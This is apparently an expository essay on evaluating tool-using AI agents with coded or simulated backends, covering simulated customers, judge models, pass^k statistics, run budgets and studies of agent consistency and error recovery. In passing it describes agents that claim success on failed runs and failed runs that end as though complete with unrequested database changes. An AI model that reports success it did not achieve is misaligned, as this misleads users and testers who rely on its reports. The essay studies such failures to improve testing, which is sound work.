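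The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4, the best agent, passed 33.8% of the scenarios according to the strictest judge and 58.6% according to the most lenient. All five judges ranked it first, so the ranking was again more stable than the scores. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which judge is right without an independent human reference. With a coded backend, they could have settled many of these disagreements by looking at the data.

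### The simulated customer

Many testbeds with coded backends, like τ-bench, still use a language model to play the customer. Dana's request doesn't need one because her first message contains everything the agent needs to know. But if the agent must ask which lamp she means, or get her approval before issuing the refund, the testbed has to supply her reply, and a simple program can't anticipate every way the agent might ask. A language model can handle varied phrasing, but even with random sampling turned off, its replies would change with the agent's wording.

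*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well such simulated customers follow their instructions. In one scenario, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange his keyboard for a full-size one with clicky keys and a backlight. He should accept one without a backlight only if the agent tells him that no keyboard meets all his requirements. If the simulated Yusuf mentions this fallback in his first message, the agent no longer has to explain that his first choice is unavailable and find out what he would accept instead. The agent may still leave the database in the correct state and pass, but the test was easier than the designer intended.

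Zheng and colleagues call a success "illusory" if the simulated customer failed any of twelve checks. For example, the customer might reveal information too early, make up an order number or accept an option that the scenario rules out. With five existing methods of simulating customers, between 48.1% and 60.6% of the agent's successes were illusory. Their method, ARGUS, keeps the customer's remaining goals in a separate list. At each turn, the model updates the list using four fixed operations (add, remove, modify or leave unchanged) and then writes the customer's next message. ARGUS reduced the share of illusory successes to 33.6%.

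A success counts as illusory if the agent made even one slip, whether or not the slip affected the result, so these figures don't mean that the agent should have failed half of the runs it passed. Qwen3-235B both played the agent and judged its runs for slips, although experts who checked the behavioral scores it gave found that they matched human judgment well.

A badly simulated customer can also make the test harder, for instance by ending the conversation before mentioning every request. On a corrected version of τ²-bench, replacing the standard simulated customer with ARGUS raised the same agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. Even with the standard simulator, the agent's retail score ranged from 32.6% to 56.0% depending on which model played the customer. The tasks, the coded backend and the agent were the same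 throughout. A success rate from a testbed like this is difficult to interpret unless the tester reports which model played the customer and how.

### When an inferred answer is good enough

A model that infers the outcome may make the same mistake as the agent. Suppose the agent refunds Dana's older lamp, O-101, and writes, "I've refunded the lamp that arrived yesterday." A coded backend records the refund for O-101. A state tracker that relies on the conversation might use the agent's description and record a refund for the newer lamp, O-102, and a judge might then accept that record.

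Such correlated errors do far more damage than random ones. For example, an agent might fail 20 of 100 runs and claim success in 10 of those failures. Two evaluators might each give 8 wrong verdicts on these runs, making both 92% accurate. If the first evaluator's errors are random, it will miss about one of the ten false successes. If the second evaluator's errors all fall on false successes, it will miss eight of them, and the agent's success rate will appear to be 88% instead of 80%.

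None of these studies measures how often the errors coincide. Chuang and colleagues switched to another company's model, which is a good test for favoritism but can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. *EnvSimBench* provides weak evidence that such mistakes exist. On a call that verifies a one-time password, models from three companies predicted the same three changes and missed the same two, but one of the two was the clock time, which the models had no way to know.

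Supporters of simulated backends can reply that a precise result on 40 tools is weak evidence about the other 241 that a company's agent will use. A model can also answer a reasonable call that the designers of a coded backend never anticipated. Coded checks make mistakes too. Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 runs that a rule-based scorer had rejected and found that half were correct.

This is a good argument for using simulated backends in training, in early tests of unfinished tools, and in broad searches for the kinds of request an agent handles badly. They can also rank agents whose abilities differ widely. The argument is much weaker for measuring reliability. If a simulator spoils 5% of runs at random, even a perfect agent will appear to succeed eight times in a row on only about 66% of tasks (0.95⁸). Measuring the accuracy of a warning signal is harder still. If the signal is a judge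 model's verdict and the "true" outcome is another model's, the result shows only how often the two models agree.

A language model can also write the backend's code once, and the code then runs without the model. *EnvSimBench* took its environments from EnvScaler, which generates them this way. The code may contain mistakes, but they are the same in every run, and a person can find and fix them. Tang and colleagues object that this approach needs expensive models and a complicated process, and that the tasks can't adapt to the agent during training. Fixed tasks are an advantage for repeated measurements, however.

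A simulated customer can make a test result wrong even when the backend is coded. If the model playing Dana asks for a refund on the wrong lamp, an agent that does as she asks and truthfully reports it will be recorded as a false success. The simplest protection is to put everything the agent needs into the first message, as in Dana's original request. If the task must include a conversation, the tester should check what the customer said before counting the failure against the agent.

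## How many runs are needed and what they cost

An agent attempts 40 tasks once each and passes 32, for a score of 80%. If it attempts the same tasks again, it might score 73% or 88%, although nobody has changed anything. The number of runs a tester needs depends on where this variation comes from.

### Three sources of variation

Some tasks are harder than others, the agent makes different choices on different attempts, and the environment may respond differently to the same call. Suppose a run counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the overall pass rate is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and it divides exactly into three parts:

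```
total variance =
    task differences:        how much the pass rate varies between tasks
  + environment randomness:  how much it varies with the environment's
                             behavior, within a task
  + agent randomness:        how much the result still varies when the
                             task and the environment are both fixed
```

A deterministic backend removes the variance that comes from the environment. Suppose the refund desk's database returned Dana's two lamps in random order. An agent refunds the right lamp in 90% of runs when the newer lamp comes first and in 50% when the older one does, so it passes 70% of the time. The variance of one result is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), of which 0.04 comes from the order of the lamps and 0.17 from the agent. Sorting the database's results removes the 0.04.

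This doesn't necessarily make the results steadier. If the designer sorts the older lamp first, the agent passes half the time and the variance rises to 0.25, though all of it now comes from the agent.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) builds tests this way. The tools return fixed outputs and a script supplies the user's messages, which leaves only the model's randomness. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds some randomness to the environment. Its simulated services return an error or a delayed reply on 25% of calls, to test whether agents recover, but the software doesn't fix the random seed, so two runs face different errors. A judge model also determines 40% to 60% of each score, and its verdicts can vary, unlike those of an oracle that only compares databases.

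### Why temperature zero doesn't make an agent deterministic

The same prompt may produce different replies even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each next piece of text. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, which should make its replies repeatable. The *ClawEnvKit* paper says this too, but adds that it may not hold because the team reached its models through OpenRouter, a service that may send the same request to different providers.

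Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. They also warn that services like OpenRouter may offer versions of one model with different numerical precision under a single name. Setting the temperature to zero can't prevent either problem.

Replies to the same prompt can vary even on one provider's unchanged model. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect that order. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In a chat this may only change the wording, but for an agent it can change a tool call and every step after it.

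Even if testers could remove all this variation, they might not want to. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task at its normal temperature might, at temperature zero, always solve some tasks and never solve others. Testing at zero would then not measure the reliability customers experience, unless the company also deploys the agent at zero.

Stored replies cause a similar problem. Bhardwaj warns that some providers save their answers to identical requests, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If ten runs return the same saved answer, they should be counted as one run.

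### Estimating pass^k

If an agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, then pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. The tester doesn't know pᵢ, only that c of n runs passed. The standard estimate for one task is

```
C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. The tester then averages it over the tasks.

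Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants pass^4. There are 210 ways to choose four runs from ten, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.33.

The shortcut of calculating 0.8⁴, which gives 0.41, is too high on average. If an agent's true chance of success is 80%, its true pass^4 is 0.41. Over many sets of ten runs, the formula with combinations averages exactly that value, while the shortcut averages 0.47 because the fourth power exaggerates lucky sets more than unlucky ones.

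The estimate for a single task is still very rough. It is 0.17 with 7 successes and 0.60 with 9, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks. It also requires at least k runs per task. *ClawEnvKit* runs each task three times, the minimum for its version of pass^3, and all three runs must score at least 0.5, so each task contributes either 0 or 1.

A steady agent and an erratic one that both average 80% differ in pass^k and in where their variance comes from:

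| | Fails the same 8 of 40 tasks every time | Fails 20% of runs on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass^1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Variance from task differences | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance from agent randomness | 0 | 0.16 |

The drop from pass^1 to pass^2 equals the agent-randomness part of the variance, because the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Two runs per task are therefore enough for a first estimate of the split.

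In *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026), a coding agent based on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, attempted 48 programming tasks twice with no change between the attempts. It solved 22 tasks both times and failed 17 both times, and the outcome changed on the other 9. That gives a pass^1 of 55% and a pass^2 of 46%. The drop is 0.094, out of a total variance of 0.247, so about 38% of the variation came from differences between attempts at the same task and the rest from differences between tasks. The agent worked on real code rather than a mock backend, so the environment may have caused some of the changes. With only nine changes, the true share of unstable tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32%.

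### What a clean record proves

If an agent's true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The true failure rate could still be as high as 5% after 60 runs without a failure, or 1% after 300.

Rehan recommends ten runs per test for ordinary cases, with at least nine passes, and 50 runs with no failures for high-risk cases, such as those involving personal data. By the same calculation, 50 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of almost 6%. The rule for ordinary cases is much weaker, because an agent that fails 20% of the time has a 38% chance of passing at least nine runs out of ten. Rehan didn't carry out these repeats, and notes that they would multiply the 30 to 60 minutes each version of a specification already takes.

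An agent with some failures needs even more runs if its pass rate is close to the required level. In Bhardwaj's example, a company requires an 85% pass rate and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the 95% interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the agent's true pass rate might still be below 85%. The lower end is 83% after 100 runs and just above 85% after 200. Bhardwaj's software therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that justify neither a pass nor a fail.

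### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

All of these limits assume independent runs. Repeated runs of one task share its difficulty, so they reveal less about other tasks than the same number of runs on different tasks. If a tester runs m tasks n times each, the variance of the average score is

```
task differences / m  +  agent randomness / (m × n)
```

More repeats reduce only the second part of the variance. The table shows the effect if the variance splits as it did for Renor's coding agent and the tester wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

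| Design | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | ±15.4 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 400 | ±12.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 400 | ±8.2 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | ±4.9 points |

Treating the 400 runs on 40 tasks as independent would give a margin of error of ±4.9 points instead of ±12.5. To avoid this mistake, a tester can draw 40 tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and include all ten runs each time a task is drawn. The tester then recalculates the score, repeats the draw several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

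The same problem affects the limit on the failure rate for clean records. If an agent passes 30 tasks ten times each, those 300 runs aren't enough to conclude that it will fail at most 1% of the time on new tasks. If it tends to fail the same tasks every time, like the agent that always fails the same eight, the runs provide closer to 30 runs' worth of evidence, and the limit is about 10%.

Tasks can resemble each other too. Rai's 119 tasks came from 21 templates, and the 1,040 tasks in *ClawEnvKit* are ten variations on each of 104 scenarios. The tester should keep tasks from the same template or scenario together.

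Repeating tasks is still useful because pass^k can't be measured without repeats. Also, if the 40 tasks are all the company wants the agent to do, their difficulty no longer adds uncertainty, and the margin for 400 runs falls to ±3 points.

With too few tasks, even the ranking of agents can change. In Li and colleagues' tests of eight models on their *ClawEnvKit* benchmark, MiniMax M2.7 beat MiniMax M2.5 by almost 6 points on all 1,040 tasks but lost to it by more than 6 on a 104-task version. M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the small one, which contradicts their claim that scores on the two sets differ by less than 2%. Differences of this size aren't surprising with 104 tasks, because if each task were scored as a simple pass or failure, the margin of error for an agent near 50% would be almost 10 points.

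### Comparing two versions of an agent

To find out whether a change to an agent's prompt helped, a tester can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and look at the difference on each task. This cancels out most of the variation in difficulty. If the versions attempt different tasks, one may get the easier ones.

By Renor's figures, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement requires about 390 tasks per version if each version has a separate list of tasks, but only about 150 if they share one list. Detecting a 5-point improvement requires about 590 shared tasks. These numbers assume one run of each version on each task. They also depend on how often outcomes change by chance, so a tester should first run the unchanged agent twice to measure this, as Renor did.

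Renor wanted to test a change that gave the agent a form of memory. When a conversation became too long, the software around the agent trimmed it, and the agent lost its earlier findings. The modified agent received its most recent finding again after each trim. On the first 48 tasks, it solved 29 and the original solved 25, an improvement of 8.3 percentage points.

The two versions had different outcomes on only six of the 48 tasks, and the modified agent won five of those. If the memory had no effect, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. On a second try, the original agent solved all five tasks it had lost. Renor then ran both versions on 50 new tasks, where the modified agent solved 18 and the original solved 23. Over all 98 tasks, the modified agent solved 47 and the original solved 48.

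Nine of the first 48 tasks changed outcome with no treatment. Renor calculated that with this much noise, a 48-task test can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. A developer who had stopped after those 48 tasks might well have kept the memory feature. The study's 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.3, so a modest benefit from the memory is still possible.

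### A worked budget

Computing the mock backend's replies costs almost nothing. Nearly all the expense comes from the language model, whose provider charges by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long.

An agent might call its model eight times per run, starting with 2,350 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the customer's request. The model has no memory between calls, so each later call contains everything so far plus about 400 new tokens. The eight calls add up to about 30,000 input tokens. If the model writes 250 tokens per call, the run has 2,000 output tokens.

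A test with 40 tasks and ten runs each, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, costs:

| | Tokens per run | Tokens for 400 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30,000 | 12 million | $24 |
| Output | 2,000 | 0.8 million | $8 |
| Total | 32,000 | 12.8 million | $32 |

Each run costs 8 cents. Longer tasks cost disproportionately more because every call resends the conversation so far. With 16 calls instead of 8, the input would nearly triple to about 86,000 tokens.

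The choice of model affects the cost even more. On September 24, 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded list prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, the same 400 runs would have cost $1.52 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $240 with Claude Opus 4.1. Both models now have successors, so a new estimate needs current prices.

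Li and colleagues, who ran everything on a single Mac, estimate similar costs for *ClawEnvKit*. One pass through its 1,040 tasks costs $20 to $50 with Claude Haiku, $30 to $80 with GPT-5.4 and $100 to $300 with Claude Opus. Across the three models, that is 2 to 29 cents per run. Ten runs per task would cost $200 to $3,000.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, testing nine models on nine benchmarks that included web browsing, programming and scientific research. Each run cost $1.84 on average, 23 times as much as in the worked budget. Their agents often used hundreds of thousands of tokens per run, so the difference is probably due mainly to longer tasks. Testing with a mock backend is cheap mostly because designers can keep the tasks short.

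### Ways to spend less

Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed. In the worked example, about 25,000 of the 30,000 input tokens repeat text from an earlier call in the same run. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for those repeated tokens, the total would fall from $32 to about $14. The model still writes a new reply each time, so the runs remain valid.

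A tester who saves the agent's replies can replay the run for free to check that the backend still behaves the same way after a repair. But the replay contains no new decisions by the agent, so it doesn't count as another run.

The tester can also score saved runs again. Suppose the shop decides that the note on a refund matters after all. If the tester has kept the final database from each run, a new oracle can check all 400 runs without calling the model again. Having a judge model read the saved transcripts, at about 5,500 tokens each, would cost between $4 and $5 for all 400, plus a little for the verdicts. The tester could also compare several judges on the same runs.

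Bhardwaj's headline saving of 100% comes from checking stored runs. AgentAssay, the software described in the report, can check them for broken rules or unused tools without paying for model calls. It can't determine from old runs whether a new version of the agent has become worse. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this requires fresh runs of the new version, but says the old version's results can be reused as the baseline, which halves the number of runs.

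AgentAssay can also stop a test early. It uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. After each run, the software updates a ratio that shows how much better the lower rate explains the results so far:

- The ratio starts at 1.
- A pass multiplies it by 8/9 (0.8 divided by 0.9).
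- A failure multiplies it by 2 (0.2 divided by 0.1).
- If the ratio falls to about 0.105, the test stops and accepts the agent.
- If it rises to 18, the test stops and reports a decline.

These limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing a real decline to about 10%. An agent that never fails is accepted after 20 runs, and each failure adds six or seven more.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, early stopping reduced the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. But every run passed, so there was no decline to detect, and the method stopped as early as it could. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would need a little over 50 runs on average, a reduction of about half. The runs were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model. The percentage reduction doesn't depend on run length, but the experiments provide little evidence about how longer tasks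 would behave.

The tester has to set the stopping rule before the test begins. Someone who checks the results after every run and stops when they look good will accept too many bad agents. The tasks should also be in random order, because a group of easy tasks at the start could end the test too soon.

Studying warning signals requires failures, so early stopping is unsuitable here. An agent that passes 80% of its runs produces about 80 failures in 400 runs. One that passes 95% produces only 20, so collecting 80 would take 1,600 runs, or $128 at 8 cents each.

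## Experiments that repeat the same task against fixed tools

Suppose an agent passes eight of ten runs at Dana's refund desk. The tools are deterministic, so the two failures must have started with something the agent did differently. The pass rate doesn't show what that was, or whether the agent could have recovered from it. In several experiments, researchers have compared runs step by step to find out.

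### The same tools with different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact and sending an email, or finding a free slot in a calendar and booking it. The agents had ten simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers, for a total of 1,140 runs.

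Tool-sequence similarity, one of the study's two measures, compares the ordered lists of tool names from two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If one run calls `list_orders` and then `refund`, and another calls `list_orders` twice before `refund`, they differ by one insertion and the longer list has three calls, so their similarity is 0.67.

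Argument consistency compares the arguments the agent entered at each step. It is the number of argument-value pairs that appear in both calls, divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two calls. If two refunds for O-102 differ only in the note, they share three pairs out of five, because each note counts as a separate pair, and the score is 0.6.

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but filled in the arguments differently. Their closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

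Yagubyan then looked at whether inconsistent behavior is associated with failure. Model-task combinations with a similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded in 90.2% of runs, and the others in 61.2%. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless. Yagubyan also recommends that companies compare the first two tool calls of each run with a reference run and flag any deviation. Companies can do this without knowing the right answer.

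The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the gap of 29 points suggests. The correlation between similarity and success is 0.32, so similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Similarity is also measured across ten runs together, so the result shows that some combinations of model and task are less reliable than others. It doesn't show that the run that differs from the rest is the one that fails, which a company would need to know to monitor individual runs. Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring, because omitting a required tool both makes a run fail and lowers the similarity.

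Differences in arguments can do harm in the refund task. An agent that refunds O-102 in one run and O-101 in the next has called the same tools in the same order, so its similarity is 1. Its argument consistency for the refund is 0.6, the same as for two refunds with different notes, even though the notes don't matter and the different order number means a refund for the wrong lamp. In the ThinkingBox tests, Li and colleagues found at least one wrong field value in 78% of failed runs, although some of those values may have been wrong because the agent never updated them.

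The tasks were also very short, with agents making an average of 1.9 tool calls on the easy tasks and 3.0 on the hard ones. Yagubyan reports that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, but those steps make up most of such a short run. The tools did not save changes, so a calendar listing could not show a meeting that the agent had just booked. The scoring checks covered the tool calls and the closing message, but would not detect a duplicate email.

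Vague requests had a clearer effect. Argument consistency was 0.52 on tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on the others, though only four tasks were vague. Five of the six models had similarities between 0.87 and 0.92, with the small GPT-4.1-mini highest, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.71. The newest of the six dates from May 2025, and the study does not show whether current models would follow the same pattern on tasks with ten or twenty calls.

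### What happens after a mistake

In longer tasks, an early mistake can spoil the later steps. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool takes a number, applies a hidden arithmetic formula and returns a new number. The agent has to check whether the new number is even or odd to choose the next tool, then pass the number to that tool.

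They scored every step in two ways. In one version, the agent saw a correct history up to that point, whatever it had done before. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier results. The difference between the two is the damage from its own mistakes, since a longer conversation alone would lower both scores. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

| Calls in the chain | Correct after a correct history | Correct in the agent's own run | Share lost |
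|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

In chains of six calls, the agent lost 69% of the accuracy it had with a correct history. ALLaM 7B, another small model, lost 68%. Larger models lost much less because they rarely made mistakes. Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 steps of its own runs. Llama 3.3 70B lost nothing in chains of four calls, but that was partly luck, because six of its seven errors came on the last call and so could not affect later ones. In chains of six it lost 19%, though that figure is based on only 12 chains.

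The samples are small because the team ran everything on the free tier of Groq, a hosting company. Daily token limits determined how many chains each model could attempt, from 273 for Llama 3.1 8B to 49 for Llama 3.3 70B. A sixth model used up its allowance in pilot runs and completed no chains.

Noorain and colleagues also wanted to know how often agents recover from a mistake. Of 580 wrong steps that had another step after them, not one was followed by a correct step. This looks like evidence that agents never recover, but the scoring rule made any other result almost impossible. An example with invented formulas shows why:

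1. The chain starts with 12. Because 12 is even, the correct choice is tool A, which multiplies by 7, adds 3 and returns 87.
2. Because 87 is odd, the correct next call is tool B with the number 87.
3. Suppose the agent wrongly chooses tool B at the start. B multiplies by 4 and adds 9, so the agent receives 57.
4. Because 57 is odd, the agent now follows the rule correctly and calls tool B with 57. The scorer expects B with 87 and marks the call as wrong.
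5. The agent has never seen 87 and can't calculate it, because A's formula is hidden. The same is true of every later number on the correct path.

After a mistake, a run can become correct again only by coincidence. The chance of this is about 1 in 100,000 at each step, so the expected number of such coincidences over 580 steps is 0.006. An agent that repaired a fifth of its mistakes would therefore have the same score as one that never repaired any.

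The scoring rule also determined how much damage a mistake appeared to do. Agents scored zero on all 869 steps they took after leaving the correct path, so the damage was 100% by definition. When the team fitted a statistical model to the data, it estimated the damage at 92% for one small model and 73% for the other. Both estimates came from the statistical model's assumptions, yet the fitting procedure passed the standard checks.

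If an agent gets each step right 57% of the time and receives no credit after its first mistake, it will lose 62% over six steps by arithmetic alone. Most of the 69% loss in the table therefore reflects how often the agent left the correct path, and is little evidence of how well it coped afterwards.

To measure that, Noorain and colleagues checked whether each call was right given the number the agent actually held. In the example, calling tool B with 57 counts as correct. They had saved the models' replies, so they could rescore the old runs without calling the models again. By this measure, a previous mistake reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 15% and ALLaM 7B's by 32%, instead of 100%. The uncertainty ranges are wide (2% to 27% for Llama and 7% to 50% for ALLaM), but both exclude zero, so mistakes do make the agents somewhat worse at following the rule.

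ALLaM's figure is hard to interpret because the model tended to choose the wrong tool, as if it were applying the rule in reverse. The test of arguments was also very easy, since the agent only had to copy a number from the previous reply. All 389 errors after a correct history were wrong tool choices.

When calls are scored by the state the agent holds, they can count as correct even though the task has failed. Suppose an agent refunds Dana's older lamp, O-101, by mistake, then correctly looks up refund R-1 and confirms it. The later calls are right given what the agent did, but Dana still has the wrong refund. This scoring helps a developer find where an agent goes wrong, and a check on the terminal state shows whether the job is done.

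A check on the terminal state also allows for recovery better than a fixed path does. An agent that looks up Ben's orders by mistake and then looks up Dana's can still end with the correct data and pass. Noorain and colleagues count τ-bench among the tests that compare agents with a fixed reference, but they acknowledge that their result may apply only to tasks with hidden numbers. A terminal-state check is most like a fixed path when the agent can't undo an action. After the agent issues the wrong refund, no later call at the refund desk leads to the expected terminal state.

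Before using real models, the team tested its software with six simulated agents whose behavior it had programmed. This exposed seven faults, including one that gave the two versions of the test different numbers of retries. But the simulated agents "recovered" from mistakes by reading the correct number from the test program, which no real model can do, so recovery seemed measurable when it wasn't.

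The simulated agents also took the current state from the program's memory instead of the conversation, so they would have passed every test even if the software had never sent them the tools' replies. Real replies revealed another fault in an early version of the code for reading the models' answers, which would have rejected 319 of 394 replies from Qwen3.6 27B, the model that made no mistakes. A tester who has checked an oracle with scripted runs therefore also needs to read a few complete runs by a real model.

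### Twenty attempts at each business task

ThinkingBox avoids the fixed-path problem by grading the final database. Li and colleagues ran 18 models on its 507 tasks 20 times each, for 10,140 runs per model. The table shows how many tasks each of six models solved every time, sometimes, or never.

| Model | Average success | Solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
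| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra resembles the steady agent described earlier and Kimi the erratic one. Astra solves 231 tasks every time, compared with 68 for Kimi, while Kimi solves 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra.

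The published pass^20 figures are slightly higher than these counts imply. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes adds 0.36 to the total. The standard formula would give that task zero, which they say makes weak models hard to tell apart. For GPT-5.4, their method gives 30.6%, although the model solved only 25.2% of tasks all 20 times. For Opus 5, both methods give 47.5%.

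GPT-5.4-mini writes the simulated customer's replies with some randomness, which causes some of the variation. This probably matters little for the strongest agents, which rarely ask the customer anything. In a sample of 1,000 conversations per agent, Opus 5 received 527 replies after the fixed opening message, while GLM-5.1, a weaker model, received 2,762. The customer therefore said nothing more in at least 473 of Opus 5's conversations.

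Technical errors are a more serious problem for perfect records. ThinkingBox counts a crash or a failed request to the model's provider as a failure by the agent. In the same sample, such errors ended 63 of the 9,157 conversations in which the customer replied, or about 0.7%. This barely changes an average, but if every run had the same chance of an error, even a perfect agent would solve only about 87% of tasks 20 times out of 20.

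Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that they rarely looked like failures. In 81%, the agent made at least one call that changes data and then ended the conversation normally, without an open question. In 43%, the database contained a change that the task didn't call for.

They also sorted the failures by type. On average, 80% involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. This share probably overstates how often such errors caused the failure, because the team checked for them first and gave each run only one label. But it does suggest that many agents fail in longer tasks because they do not recover from errors. Noorain and colleagues could not observe recovery in their chains.

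### Whether newer models are more consistent

A model with a higher average success rate isn't necessarily more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which agents answer by browsing the web, running code and reading files. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, to remove the largest source of randomness.

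They divide reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds or fails all five times, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because five coin tosses sometimes agree by chance.

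Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but outcome consistency remained low and improved little. Agents used similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order more. This is compatible with the high similarity in Yagubyan's study, since two or three calls can be ordered in only a few ways.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the formula gives the maximum consistency score to an agent that fails a task five times out of five. A weak model's consistency score therefore rises with every task that is beyond its ability.

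Confidence has improved more than consistency, but unevenly. After each run, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with the true outcomes in two ways:

- **Calibration** is the match between confidence and success. Among runs that an agent rates at 80, about 80% should succeed.
- **Discrimination** is the ability to tell good runs from bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

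An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which runs to check because they don't discriminate between successes and failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

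The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. A judge model counted the violations, so these figures are less certain than the pass rates.

The ThinkingBox results suggest that the finding on consistency may already be out of date. GPT-5.2 solved 386 of the 507 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4, 358 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 129 for GPT-6 Astra. The number of such tasks also fell from 215 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 160 for Opus 5. Astra and Opus 5 are newer than any model that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

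Astra was more consistent than GPT-5.4 in both its failures and its successes. It never solved 147 tasks and solved 231 every time, compared with 45 and 128 for GPT-5.4. These results come from a single testbed, ThinkingBox, which accepts only one final state per task, so Astra may have consistently reached a different but defensible outcome on some of the tasks it never solved.

### Fixed tools and a changing world

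τ-bench tasks have fixed data, but agents in GAIA search the live web, where a run may fail because a page has changed or didn't load. Some of the inconsistency in the GAIA results may therefore come from the web instead of the agents.

Fixed tools keep such failures out of the results, but a company's real tools change. Suppose an agent always finds Dana's newer lamp by reading a field called `delivered`, and passes 20 times out of 20. If the shop renames the field to `arrival_date`, the agent may work out what it means, or it may fail every time. More runs with the old tools would not show which. Yagubyan similarly argues that testing with fixed tools may overstate how consistent agents are with real tools, whose replies vary.

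Rabanser and colleagues tested some changes of this kind by renaming fields, changing the format of dates and times, and wrapping the tools' replies in an extra layer. Most models did nearly as well as before. Many had more trouble when the customer's request was reworded with typos and abbreviations, even though it contained the same information.

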